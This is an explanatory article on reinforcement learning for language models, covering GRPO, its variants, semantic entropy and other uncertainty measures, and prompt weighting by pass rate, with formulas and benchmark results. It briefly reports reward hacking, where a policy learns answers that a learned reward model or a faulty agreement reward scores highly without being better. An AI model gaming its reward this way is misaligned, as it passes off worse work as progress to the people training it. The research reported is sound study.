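# Using a language model's uncertainty as a training signal in reinforcement learning

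## Reinforcement learning from groups of sampled answers

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model answers a question, a rule scores the answer, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual methods for mathematics and programming sample several answers to each question, and the spread of those answers indicates how uncertain the model is. A model that reaches the same result eight times out of eight is less uncertain than one that reaches eight different results. Researchers use this spread to set how strongly each question changes the model, or to replace an answer key by rewarding answers that agree with one another. The second use saves a great deal of human labour and lets the model learn from questions that nobody has solved, but the answers may agree and still be wrong.

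Both uses build on one training procedure, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

### Policies, rollouts and verifiable rewards

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a question and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then samples the next token from those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each situation, so the model is a policy whose actions are tokens. A rollout is one complete answer, including the reasoning, that the policy produces during training. Because sampling is random, the same question can produce different rollouts.

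The reward is a number attached to each rollout. A verifiable reward comes from a check that a computer can run, such as whether the final answer matches the known correct one (the gold answer), whether a program passes its tests, or whether a proof checker accepts a proof. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest version for mathematics, a reward of 1 if the rollout contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer. A policy can learn to produce bad answers that the reward model scores highly, and *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives this as its reason for scoring by rule.

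### One GRPO update, step by step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO, a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) that needs less memory and computation. PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward, and compares each answer's actual reward with that prediction. GRPO instead estimates the expected reward from the rewards of a group of answers to the same question. An update on one question q works as follows.

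1. The current policy, which the formulas call π_old, produces a group of G rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* used G = 64 and *DAPO* 16; 8 is also common.
2. The checker gives each rollout i a reward rᵢ.
3. The trainer subtracts the group's average reward μ from each reward.
4. The trainer divides the result by the group's standard deviation σ. This gives the advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ)/σ.
5. Every token in rollout i receives the same advantage Aᵢ. The optimiser raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest, within limits.

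The limits come from the quantity that the optimiser maximises:

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ { min[ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ] − β·KL }

Here |oᵢ| is the length of rollout i in tokens, and ρᵢₜ is the probability that the updated policy gives to token t of that rollout, divided by the probability that π_old gave it. The clip function holds this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, with ε usually 0.2. Once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more probable, the expression stops growing and the token no longer contributes to the gradient. This restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones. In *DAPO*'s example, a token at probability 0.01 reaches its limit at 0.012, while a token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach. Clipping matters only when the optimiser takes several steps on the same rollouts, because at the first step every ratio equals 1. *DeepSeekMath*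 took one step per batch of rollouts and *DAPO* took sixteen.

The last term, KL, penalises the policy for moving away from a fixed reference model, with a strength β that *DeepSeekMath* set at 0.04. Liu and colleagues and *DAPO* both leave it out. Its main purpose was to keep the policy close to the kind of text on which a learned reward model is accurate, and a rule that compares final answers is not limited to such text. PPO with human feedback keeps four models in memory (policy, reference, reward and value models), according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024). GRPO with a verifiable reward and no KL term needs only the policy.

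Suppose G = 8 and two rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. When each reward is 0 or 1 and k rollouts are correct, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, which here is √12/8 ≈ 0.433.

| Rollout | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward minus mean | +0.75 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
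| Advantage | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

The advantages sum to zero, so each of the two correct rollouts has an advantage three times as large in magnitude as each of the six wrong ones. *DAPO* scores wrong answers −1 instead of 0, but the advantages stay the same because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation remove any shift or rescaling of the rewards.

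If all eight rollouts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question contributes no update. Bay and Yearick (2026) proved a more general result in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. With rewards of 0 and 1, the first GRPO step on a question equals σ times the difference between two directions in parameter space: the average direction that makes the correct rollouts more likely and the average direction that makes the wrong rollouts more likely. σ is largest when half the rollouts are correct and zero when all are correct or all are wrong.

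Unanimous groups are common. If the model's pass rate on a question, its probability of answering correctly, is p, then a group of G answers is all right or all wrong with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. At p = 5% and G = 8, this probability is 66%. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded pass rates for one Llama model, and found that 44% of groups of eight would produce no update. With groups of 64, 17% would still produce none.

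σ measures how much the rewards vary within a group, not how much the answers vary. Eight identical wrong answers and eight different wrong answers both give σ = 0, although the model is confident in the first case and uncertain in the second. Telling these cases apart requires a measure computed on the answers themselves, such as semantic entropy.

Much of the later work uses two modifications of GRPO as baselines. Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by the standard deviation, giving the advantages in the third row of the table, and also drops the division by rollout length. They argue that dividing by length spreads a wrong answer's penalty over its tokens, so a long wrong answer is penalised less per token than a short one and the policy drifts towards longer wrong answers. They also argue that dividing by the standard deviation changes the relative weight of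 easy, middling and hard questions.

The DAPO algorithm discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling other questions until the batch contains only mixed groups. This was the last in a series of cumulative changes tested on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the model's score on AIME 2024, a contest benchmark, rose from 42% to 50% when it was added. The earlier changes included a looser upper clip (0.28), averaging over tokens instead of rollouts, and softer treatment of overlong answers. In Bay and Yearick's simulation with one-parameter policies, filling batches this way took 3.5 times the usual number of samples.

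### What people have to supply

Training methods differ in the data they need. Methods that reward agreement are among the least demanding, because they need only questions. GRPO with a verifiable reward also needs gold answers, as does SEED-GRPO, which scales each question's update by the spread of the model's answers to it. The most demanding methods need reasoning steps that people have written or graded.

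A gold answer is one short label per question, and for textbook and contest problems it often exists already. The *DAPO* team collected 17,000 such questions from the web and official competition pages, and had a language model rewrite questions with awkward answers so that each answer became an integer that a program could compare. Labelling each step of a solution takes much more work, because the labeller has to follow the argument and a new solution to the same problem needs new labels. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI study, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark each step as positive, negative or neutral. They collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or about 67 labels per problem, compared with one gold answer. *DeepSeekMath* cites an estimate that about 20% of the labels in this dataset are wrong.

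Step labels can catch a faulty derivation that happens to reach the right answer, whereas a check on the final answer gives it full marks. Lightman and colleagues used their labels to train a model that picks the best of many candidate solutions. It picked a correct one for 78.2% of test problems, more than either a model trained on final answers or a simple majority vote. Later work has tried to cut the cost of step labels. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes two ways to do this, generating the labels automatically and training the grader with formal verification tools.

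The first two grades are easy to confuse because a method whose reward needs no labels can still use labels to choose its questions. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested rewards that need no gold answers, among other settings. But before training, they sampled 16 answers per question and kept only the questions that the model answered correctly between 1 and 15 times, a selection that requires the gold answers.

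### Three ways of scoring a model

Papers in this area report accuracy under three closely related names. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) supplied the usual estimator: sample n answers, at least k of them, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n all miss. For the group above, with two correct answers out of eight, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 79%.

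For maj@k, the evaluator checks only the most common final answer among k samples. The result can differ widely from the pass rate. In the group above, the correct answer wins with two votes if the six wrong answers all differ, but loses if three of them are the same. Avg@k is the share of correct answers over k attempts at each problem. It estimates the same quantity as pass@1, with less noise, and does not rise with k.

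*DeepSeekMath* found that GRPO raised maj@k but not pass@k on two mathematics benchmarks. Training had made the model more consistent at producing correct answers to problems it could already solve, but there was little sign that it could solve new ones.

### The benchmarks and the models

Most of the evidence comes from five sets of mathematics problems. The sizes below are from *SEED-GRPO* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

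| Benchmark | Problems | Value of one problem, in points |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 3.3 |
| AMC | 83 | 1.2 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 0.2 |
| Minerva | 272 | 0.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 0.15 |

AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, consists of two papers of 15 problems each year. *MARO* (2026) notes that it requires exact numerical answers and is not multiple-choice. AMC problems come from an easier series of American contests. MATH500 is a sample from the larger MATH collection, created when Lightman and colleagues used most of the original test problems for training and kept 500 for evaluation. Minerva contains multi-step university-level problems, and OlympiadBench contains olympiad problems.

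Many papers quote the unweighted mean of the five scores, in which 30 AIME problems count as much as 675 from OlympiadBench. Solving one more AIME problem, which can happen by chance, raises that mean by two thirds of a point. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) evaluated nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points in pass@1, with the worst instability on AIME and on a 40-problem version of AMC. When it re-evaluated several published 1.5-billion-parameter models on AIME 2024, the gains over the starting model fell within the variation between seeds. The paper recommends averaging at least ten runs. Averaging reduces the variation from sampling, but the small number of problems still limits precision. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) took four samples on each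 of 59 AIME problems and still reported a margin of error of 13 to 16 points either way.

Most of the models are small open ones, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3 families. Qwen2.5-Math, the usual starting point, was trained on about a trillion additional tokens of mathematical text before any reinforcement learning, and this affects how much it gains. Rahman and colleagues trained models from both families with gold answers on eight mathematics questions. By the time the training reward levelled off, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had gained 29.7 points on MATH500 and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had gained 10.8. Liu and colleagues saw minimal gains from a Llama base model until they gave it further pretraining on mathematics.

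Qwen's starting score also depends heavily on the prompt format. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on the five benchmarks when given only the question, and 0.0% with the prompt format that DeepSeek used for its R1 models. A training run that starts from 0.0% can produce a very large improvement, mostly by restoring what the format had suppressed. A gain on Qwen therefore means little without a well-chosen baseline, and a method that works only on Qwen may work because of Qwen's pretraining.

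## Semantic entropy and other measures of a model's uncertainty

Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. It is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and largest when they all mean different things. It therefore distinguishes a repeated error from scattered ones, and it can be computed without reference answers. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced it to predict when a model's answer is wrong, and it was later used in training.

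### From sampled answers to a number

The entropy of a probability distribution is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i and the logarithm is natural. Entropy is 0 when one outcome is certain and log n when n outcomes are equally likely.

Entropy computed directly over sentences counts differences in wording as uncertainty. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy over these three strings is 0.94, and it would be the same if the second answer were "Rome". Merging the two Paris answers gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33.

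The full procedure has three steps.

1. The model samples several answers to the question, usually about ten.
2. A program sorts them into semantic clusters. Two answers share a cluster if each entails the other, meaning that the truth of either one guarantees the truth of the other. The program reads them as answers to the question, so the single word "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris".
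3. The program estimates each cluster's probability and takes the entropy over clusters.

In step 2, the program needs to compare each new answer with only one member of each existing cluster. Eight answers take 7 comparisons if they all agree and 28 if they all differ.

### How well it detects wrong answers

The usual score for such a measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has lower uncertainty than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters. Semantic entropy scored 0.83 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 0.77 on CoQA, where the model answers from a supplied passage. Counting the clusters came close on TriviaQA (0.79) but not on CoQA (0.66).

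In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues tested semantic entropy more broadly, on six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and five datasets, one of them elementary math word problems. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, against 0.69 for the entropy of the raw token sequences. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations, using gold answers, also scored 0.69, and it did worse on kinds of question missing from its training data. An AUROC of 0.79 means that when a right answer is compared with a wrong one, the wrong one has the lower semantic entropy about one time in five, so the measure is useful but far from decisive.

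Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C, a mutated protein, and sometimes wrongly answers KRAS G12D, a different mutation. They regard the AUROC of 0.79 as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations, because the AUROC also counts errors that a model makes every time, which semantic entropy is not suited to detecting.

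### Two estimators that rank questions differently

The entropy has to be estimated from a sample, because nobody can list every answer a model might give. Two formulas are in use, and both take G sampled answers that fall into K clusters, with n_k answers in cluster k.

Entropy of cluster shares: H = −Σₖ (n_k/G) log(n_k/G)

Unweighted mean: H = −(1/K) Σₖ log p_k

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, use the entropy of shares in EMPO (Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization), a method that rewards agreement. Farquhar and colleagues call the same formula discrete semantic entropy, and found that it performed about as well as their main estimator, which also uses token probabilities. The unweighted mean comes from Kuhn and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues adopted it for SEED-GRPO. With shares as the probabilities p_k, groups of eight give these values:

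| How the eight answers split | Entropy of shares | Unweighted mean |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 7–1 | 0.38 | 1.11 |
| 4–4 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 5–1–1–1 | 1.07 | 1.68 |
| 2–2–2–2 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| All different | 2.08 | 2.08 |

The two agree only when the clusters are equal in size. The unweighted mean gives a higher uncertainty for a model that gives one answer seven times out of eight than for a model split evenly between two answers. This is because the formula counts each cluster once, whatever its size, so a single stray answer contributes log 8 = 2.08 with the same weight as the other seven together. Kuhn and colleagues describe the formula as unbiased, but that would be true if it averaged over the sampled answers rather than the distinct clusters. The main estimator in the *Nature* paper weights each cluster by its probability.

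Another difficulty is that Chen and colleagues define p_k as the summed probability of the rollouts in the cluster, but give the range of their measure as 0 to log G, which is 2.08 for eight rollouts. A 500-token rollout with a typical token probability of 0.9 has a probability of about 10⁻²³, and the negative logarithm of that is 53. The stated range therefore fits cluster shares, not raw sequence probabilities.

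Small groups limit the accuracy of both formulas. A question with a hundred equally likely answers has a true entropy of 4.6, but the estimate from eight rollouts cannot exceed 2.08. A model that gives one answer 95% of the time and another 5% of the time will produce eight identical answers in 66% of groups, and the estimate for those groups will be zero.

### Errors in clustering

Clustering is easiest in mathematics. Chen and colleagues cluster two rollouts together only if their final answers are identical. Zhang and colleagues parse the answers as mathematical expressions and check whether they are equivalent, so 1/2 and 0.5 can match. Both methods compare only final answers, so a sound derivation and a faulty one count as agreement if they end in the same number.

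Measuring semantic entropy in free text requires judging whether two answers mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a small language model trained to recognise entailment, and found by hand-checking that it was 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA and 95.5% accurate on CoQA. Some of the errors come from the definition of equivalence, which requires each answer to entail the other. In the *Nature* study, a model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" at other times. The year does not entail the full date, so the method put the answers in two clusters and wrongly flagged a confabulation.

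In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues loosened the rule to merge two answers if either entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This fixes the BSkyB case, but the clusters can now depend on which answer the program processes first. For example, "1998" matches both "1 October 1998" and "3 May 1998", which contradict each other.

The same experiment tested whole paragraphs, which may agree on some points and differ on others. The researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people, split the biographies into 150 factual claims (45 of them false), and generated questions that each claim would answer. They then measured the semantic entropy of new answers to those questions. Most of the procedure's errors came from badly targeted questions.

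Clustering errors matter more once they enter a training signal. Splitting equivalent answers makes the model look more uncertain than it is. Merging different answers makes them appear to agree, and a method that rewards agreement will then reinforce them. Zhang and colleagues report that their early attempts on free-text questions used DeBERTa, which clustered answers poorly and led to "frequent reward hacking", in which the reward rises without better answers. The problem eased when they switched to a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that sees the question and judges whether two answers are equivalent. The verifier's own training was supervised, so EMPO on free text depends indirectly on labelled data, although it uses no gold answers to its own training questions. On free text, total training time was 17 to 18% longer than with GRPO for models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, and 5% longer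 for a 14-billion-parameter model. In mathematics, which needed no verifier model, the increase was 2 to 4%.

### Other measures of uncertainty

Three other measures need less computation because they use probabilities that the model already computes as it writes. Let p_t(v) be the probability of token v at position t, y_t the token sampled there, n the length of the answer and V the size of the vocabulary.

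Token entropy is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, −Σᵥ p_t(v) log p_t(v). Averaging it over a rollout's n positions gives one number for the whole rollout. Token entropy rises wherever the model has a choice of words, even if the choice does not affect the answer.

Sequence probability is the product of p_t(y_t) over all positions, so it shrinks with length. At 0.9 per token, a 100-token sequence has a probability of about 3 in 100,000. Many researchers therefore average the log-probabilities instead of summing them. Kuhn and colleagues point out that this assumes uncertainty does not depend on length and has little theoretical justification. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists the average log-probability of the sampled tokens as "trajectory-level entropy", although it does not measure how much the answers differ from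 one another.

Self-certainty measures how far the prediction at each position lies from a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, define it as

−(1/nV) Σₜ Σᵥ log(V·p_t(v))

Higher self-certainty indicates more certainty, as does lower token entropy. He and colleagues call maximising self-certainty functionally similar to minimising token entropy, but the two measures can disagree. Token entropy weights each token by its probability, whereas self-certainty weights all tokens equally and so depends heavily on how improbable the unlikely ones are. For example, in a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a token entropy of 0.17 and a self-certainty of 2.1. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.4998, 0.0001 and 0.0001 give a token entropy of 0.70 and a self-certainty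 of 3.6. The second prediction is therefore less certain by token entropy but more certain by self-certainty.

Kang and colleagues used self-certainty to choose among up to 64 responses from a Llama model. Self-certainty separated right answers from wrong ones better than perplexity (a transformation of the average log-probability), which tended to favour responses that contained no answer. But on mathematics with clear final answers, picking the most self-certain response was less accurate than a simple majority vote. Weighting the votes by self-certainty was more accurate than either method.

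The variance of the pass rate, p(1 − p), is the square of GRPO's σ and is at most 0.25. It is the only measure here that requires gold answers.

Finally, one can ask the model how sure it is. It may state a percentage, or answer yes or no when asked whether a claim is likely to be true. A variant called P(True) shows the model its own answer and measures the probability the model assigns to "True". In the *Nature* study, P(True) did worse than semantic entropy, with an average AUROC of 0.70, and so did the plain yes-or-no question on the biographies. One can ask for a model's confidence without gold answers, but testing its calibration or training it to state its confidence more accurately requires them.

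| Measure | Cost beyond writing one answer | Gold answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Several rollouts, plus comparisons between them | No |
| Token entropy | Almost none | No |
| Sequence probability | Almost none | No |
| Self-certainty | Almost none | No |
| Variance of the pass rate | Several rollouts, plus a check of each | Yes |
| Stated confidence | A few more tokens, or a second prompt | Only to test or train it |

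GRPO samples several rollouts per question in any case, so during training the extra cost of semantic entropy is only the comparisons.

### Lack of knowledge and ambiguous questions

A model's answers to the same question can differ because the model does not know the answer or because the question has more than one good answer. Uncertainty from a lack of knowledge is called epistemic, and uncertainty from randomness or ambiguity in the data is called aleatoric. More data or a better model can reduce only the epistemic kind. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives an example of an ambiguous question: "The most common type of rock in Earth's crust is?" The answer is granite for the continents and mafic rock for the ocean floor, so a well-informed model might give each answer half the time.

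Researchers disagree about how the two terms apply to semantic entropy. Farquhar and colleagues do not analyze the two kinds separately, although they attribute the errors they detect to a lack of knowledge. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) classes semantic entropy as aleatoric because it measures the randomness in the output of one fixed model. In practice, a single group of answers does not show which kind is present. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that semantic entropy from Llama-3.1-8B barely distinguished ambiguous from unambiguous questions, with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.56 on three datasets.

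Ambiguity also makes it harder to predict errors from a model's uncertainty. In the same study, error rates rose clearly with semantic entropy on unambiguous questions but only weakly on ambiguous ones. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, found a larger effect, with current uncertainty estimators performing almost at random on ambiguous questions. How general this is remains unsettled, since Staliūnaitė and colleagues also cite work in which entropy and consistency stayed reliable when several answers were valid, while stated confidence did not. Contest mathematics mostly avoids the problem because each question has one answer, but about 16% of TriviaQA's questions are underspecified.

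*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to separate the two by fixing an interpretation of the question before sampling. The total entropy then splits into two parts:

H(answer) = I(answer; interpretation) + average of H(answer given the interpretation)

The first term, the mutual information, measures the spread that comes from ambiguity. The second measures the spread that remains once the question is clear, which reflects missing knowledge. If a model always answers "granite" when the question is read as being about the continents and "mafic" when it is read as being about the ocean floor, and both readings are equally likely, the whole 0.69 comes from ambiguity. This method needs a separate group of answers for each interpretation.

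### Four cases, and the error that looks like knowledge

The table below applies each measure to four groups of eight answers. The entries in words are expectations based on the definitions, since the actual values depend on the text.

| | One right answer in many wordings | Ambiguous question, answers split 4–4 | Hard question, eight different errors | Misconception repeated eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
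| Semantic entropy | 0 | 0.69 | 2.08 | 0 |
| Token entropy | Raised by the wording | Raised where the answers diverge | Usually high | Usually low |
| Sequence probability | Low for each wording | Lowered by the split | Usually low | High if the wording is also fixed |
| Self-certainty | Can stay high | Can stay high | Usually lower | Usually high |
| p(1 − p) | 0 | 0.25 if only one answer counts as correct, 0 if both do | 0 | 0 |
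| Stated confidence | Usually high | Varies | Low only if well calibrated | Usually high |

Semantic entropy is low when the model gives the same right answer in many wordings and high when it gives many different wrong answers, as its inventors intended. The variance of the pass rate is zero in both cases, though the pass rate itself distinguishes them, since it is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. On the ambiguous question, semantic entropy is the same as for a model that splits its answers between a right one and a wrong one.

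When a model repeats the same misconception in every sampled answer, semantic entropy is zero, just as it is for a fact the model knows. Refining the clustering or the estimator can't help, because semantic entropy measures disagreement between answers and there is none. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* argues that most current methods have the same limitation, because they measure the internal consistency of a model's answers and not whether the answers are correct.

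*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in four models, using trivia and science questions. It called an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer and 15 random samples all meant the same wrong thing. It then tested how well each uncertainty measure distinguished correct answers from one type of error at a time.

| Measure | AUROC, errors that vary | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
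|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Sequence probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

On self-consistent errors, semantic entropy falls from the best of the three to the worst, and is often below chance. These errors have an entropy of about zero by definition, while some correct answers come with a little disagreement and so look less reliable than the errors. P(True) retains some signal because it does not depend on disagreement alone. Classifiers trained with gold answers on the model's internal activations did better, at 0.75 to 0.86 when tested on the dataset they were trained on, but they also lost accuracy on self-consistent errors.

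Across Qwen models from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models from 1 to 70 billion, the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly with size, while errors that vary between samples became much rarer. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the bigger models' mistakes. Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which favours likely tokens. More random sampling would break up some of the unanimous groups and so lower the count of self-consistent errors.

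Detecting these errors takes information from outside the group of answers. *Semantic Energy* (2025) proposes using the model's logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities, because they might differ between a known fact and a repeated mistake even when the answers are equally consistent. Gold answers reveal the errors directly. A second model can also help. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues improved detection by adding a classifier that reads a second model's activations, and *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) improved it using only the models' outputs. According to the latter paper, a second model doesn't help when both models share the same misconception, which may happen if their training data or architectures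 are similar.

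## Weighting prompts by how often the model solves them

The methods below use the pass rate p to measure how hard each training question, or prompt, currently is for the model, and weight the prompts accordingly, so that some change the model more than others. Computing p requires a gold answer for every prompt, so these methods cannot help decide which prompts are worth labelling. They differ in whether they give the most weight to hard, medium or easy prompts.

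The disagreement over whether to favor easy or hard examples is older than language models. Curriculum learning presents easy examples before harder ones. Hard-example mining trains on the examples where the model's error is largest. Focal loss, developed for detecting objects in images, also favors hard examples, but it does so smoothly, by multiplying the usual loss by (1 − q)^γ, where q is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. With γ = 2, an example at q = 0.9 has a hundredth of its usual loss.

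A large error on an example does not always mean there is something to learn from it. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) found in *Prioritized Training on Points That Are Learnable, Worth Learning, and Not Yet Learnt* that the hardest examples are often noisy, unlearnable or irrelevant to the task. They ranked examples by how far the current model's loss exceeded that of a second model trained on separate data, rather than by the current model's loss alone. If both models do badly on an example, there is probably little to learn from it.

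### The weights already in GRPO

GRPO already weights prompts by difficulty, although its formula has no explicit term for it. Suppose a share p of a group's G rollouts is correct and rewards are 0 or 1. The mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). A correct rollout then has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), and a wrong one has −√(p/(1 − p)). Multiplying each by the number of such rollouts gives their total weight:

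Correct rollouts: pG × √((1 − p)/p) = G√(p(1 − p))

Wrong rollouts: (1 − p)G × √(p/(1 − p)) = G√(p(1 − p))

When rewards are 1 or 0 and a fraction p of the responses sampled for a prompt are correct, the mean absolute advantage in GRPO is 2√(p(1 − p)). Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so its advantages are 1 − p for correct responses and −p for incorrect ones, and their mean absolute value is 2p(1 − p).

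| Pass rate | GRPO advantage, correct rollout | GRPO advantage, wrong rollout | Mean absolute advantage, GRPO | Mean absolute advantage, Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| 1/2 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7/8 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.66 | 0.22 |

Dividing by the standard deviation weakens the preference for prompts of medium difficulty. A prompt that the model solves half the time then counts 1.5 times as much as one it solves once in eight attempts, compared with 2.3 times as much without the division.

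Each medium-difficulty prompt gets more weight than an easy or hard one, but medium prompts don't necessarily get the most weight in total, because there may be fewer of them. *MCPO* (Liao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that most prompts were either very easy or very hard for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model during training. If twice as many prompts have a pass rate of 1/8 as have a pass rate of 1/2, the harder prompts get more weight in total.

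### The symmetry argument

The derivation contains two symmetries. Within a group, the correct rollouts have the same total weight as the wrong ones. Between groups, a prompt with pass rate p has the same weight as one with pass rate 1 − p. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the first symmetry limits exploration and the second keeps training from adapting as the model improves.

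Their argument about exploration uses a simplified policy with a separate score for each complete answer. One update with learning rate η changes the score of answer b by

Δh_b = η(A_b − Cπ_b)

where π_b is the answer's current probability, C is the sum of the group's advantages, and A_b is zero if the group does not contain b. In GRPO the advantages sum to zero, so C = 0 and the scores of unsampled answers stay the same. If the trainer shrinks the advantages of correct rollouts, C becomes negative and every unsampled answer gains in proportion to its probability. Some of these answers may be correct solutions that the model has not yet tried, but the update raises unsampled wrong answers on the same terms. In a real network all answers share parameters, so unsampled answers change anyway, but the change contains no information about whether they are right.

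Yu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with eight rollouts per prompt from the MATH training set. Multiplying the advantages of correct rollouts by ten made the model's outputs less varied and lowered pass@k for k above 16 on two of three benchmarks. Dividing those advantages by ten gave better pass@k than GRPO on all three. At k = 256, the resulting model matched the untrained model, while the model trained with GRPO scored below it on two benchmarks. But training with the smaller advantages could become unstable.

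One experiment tested the symmetry between easy and hard prompts by dividing GRPO's advantages by 2√p to favour hard prompts, or by 2√(1 − p) to favour easy ones. Favouring hard prompts worked best on AIME 2025, while favouring easy ones was slightly better on MATH and AMC at pass@1. Favouring easy prompts also led to faster learning at first, but favouring hard ones did better later.

Their own method, A-GRAE, therefore changes its weights as the model improves. If m is the average reward in the current batch, the mean absolute advantage for a prompt becomes

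m√(1 − p) + (1 − m)√p

which favours easy prompts when m is low and hard ones when it is high. A-GRAE also shrinks the advantages of correct rollouts while m is low. Compared with GRPO, it raised pass@1 from 76.5% to 78.3% on MATH and from 10.3% to 11.3% on AIME 2025. The gain in pass@256 on AIME 2025 was larger, from 46.7% to 56.7%, but that is only three more problems out of 30.

### More weight on hard prompts

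*Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) favours hard prompts throughout training. It writes the advantage as ω(p)(r − p), where r is the reward and p is the model's success rate on the prompt, and compares choices of ω. Dr. GRPO corresponds to ω = 1 and GRPO to ω = 1/√(p(1 − p)). The paper's Linear-R uses 1/p, and its Sqrt-R uses 1/(p√(1 − p)). Its Plateau-R gives all prompts below p = 1/2 the same weight and follows GRPO above that.

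Under Linear-R, every wrong rollout has an advantage of −1, even when the whole group is wrong. The model learns nothing from such a group under GRPO, but Linear-R pushes it away from every answer in the group. According to Yu and colleagues' formula, this raises the scores of the answers the model did not sample.

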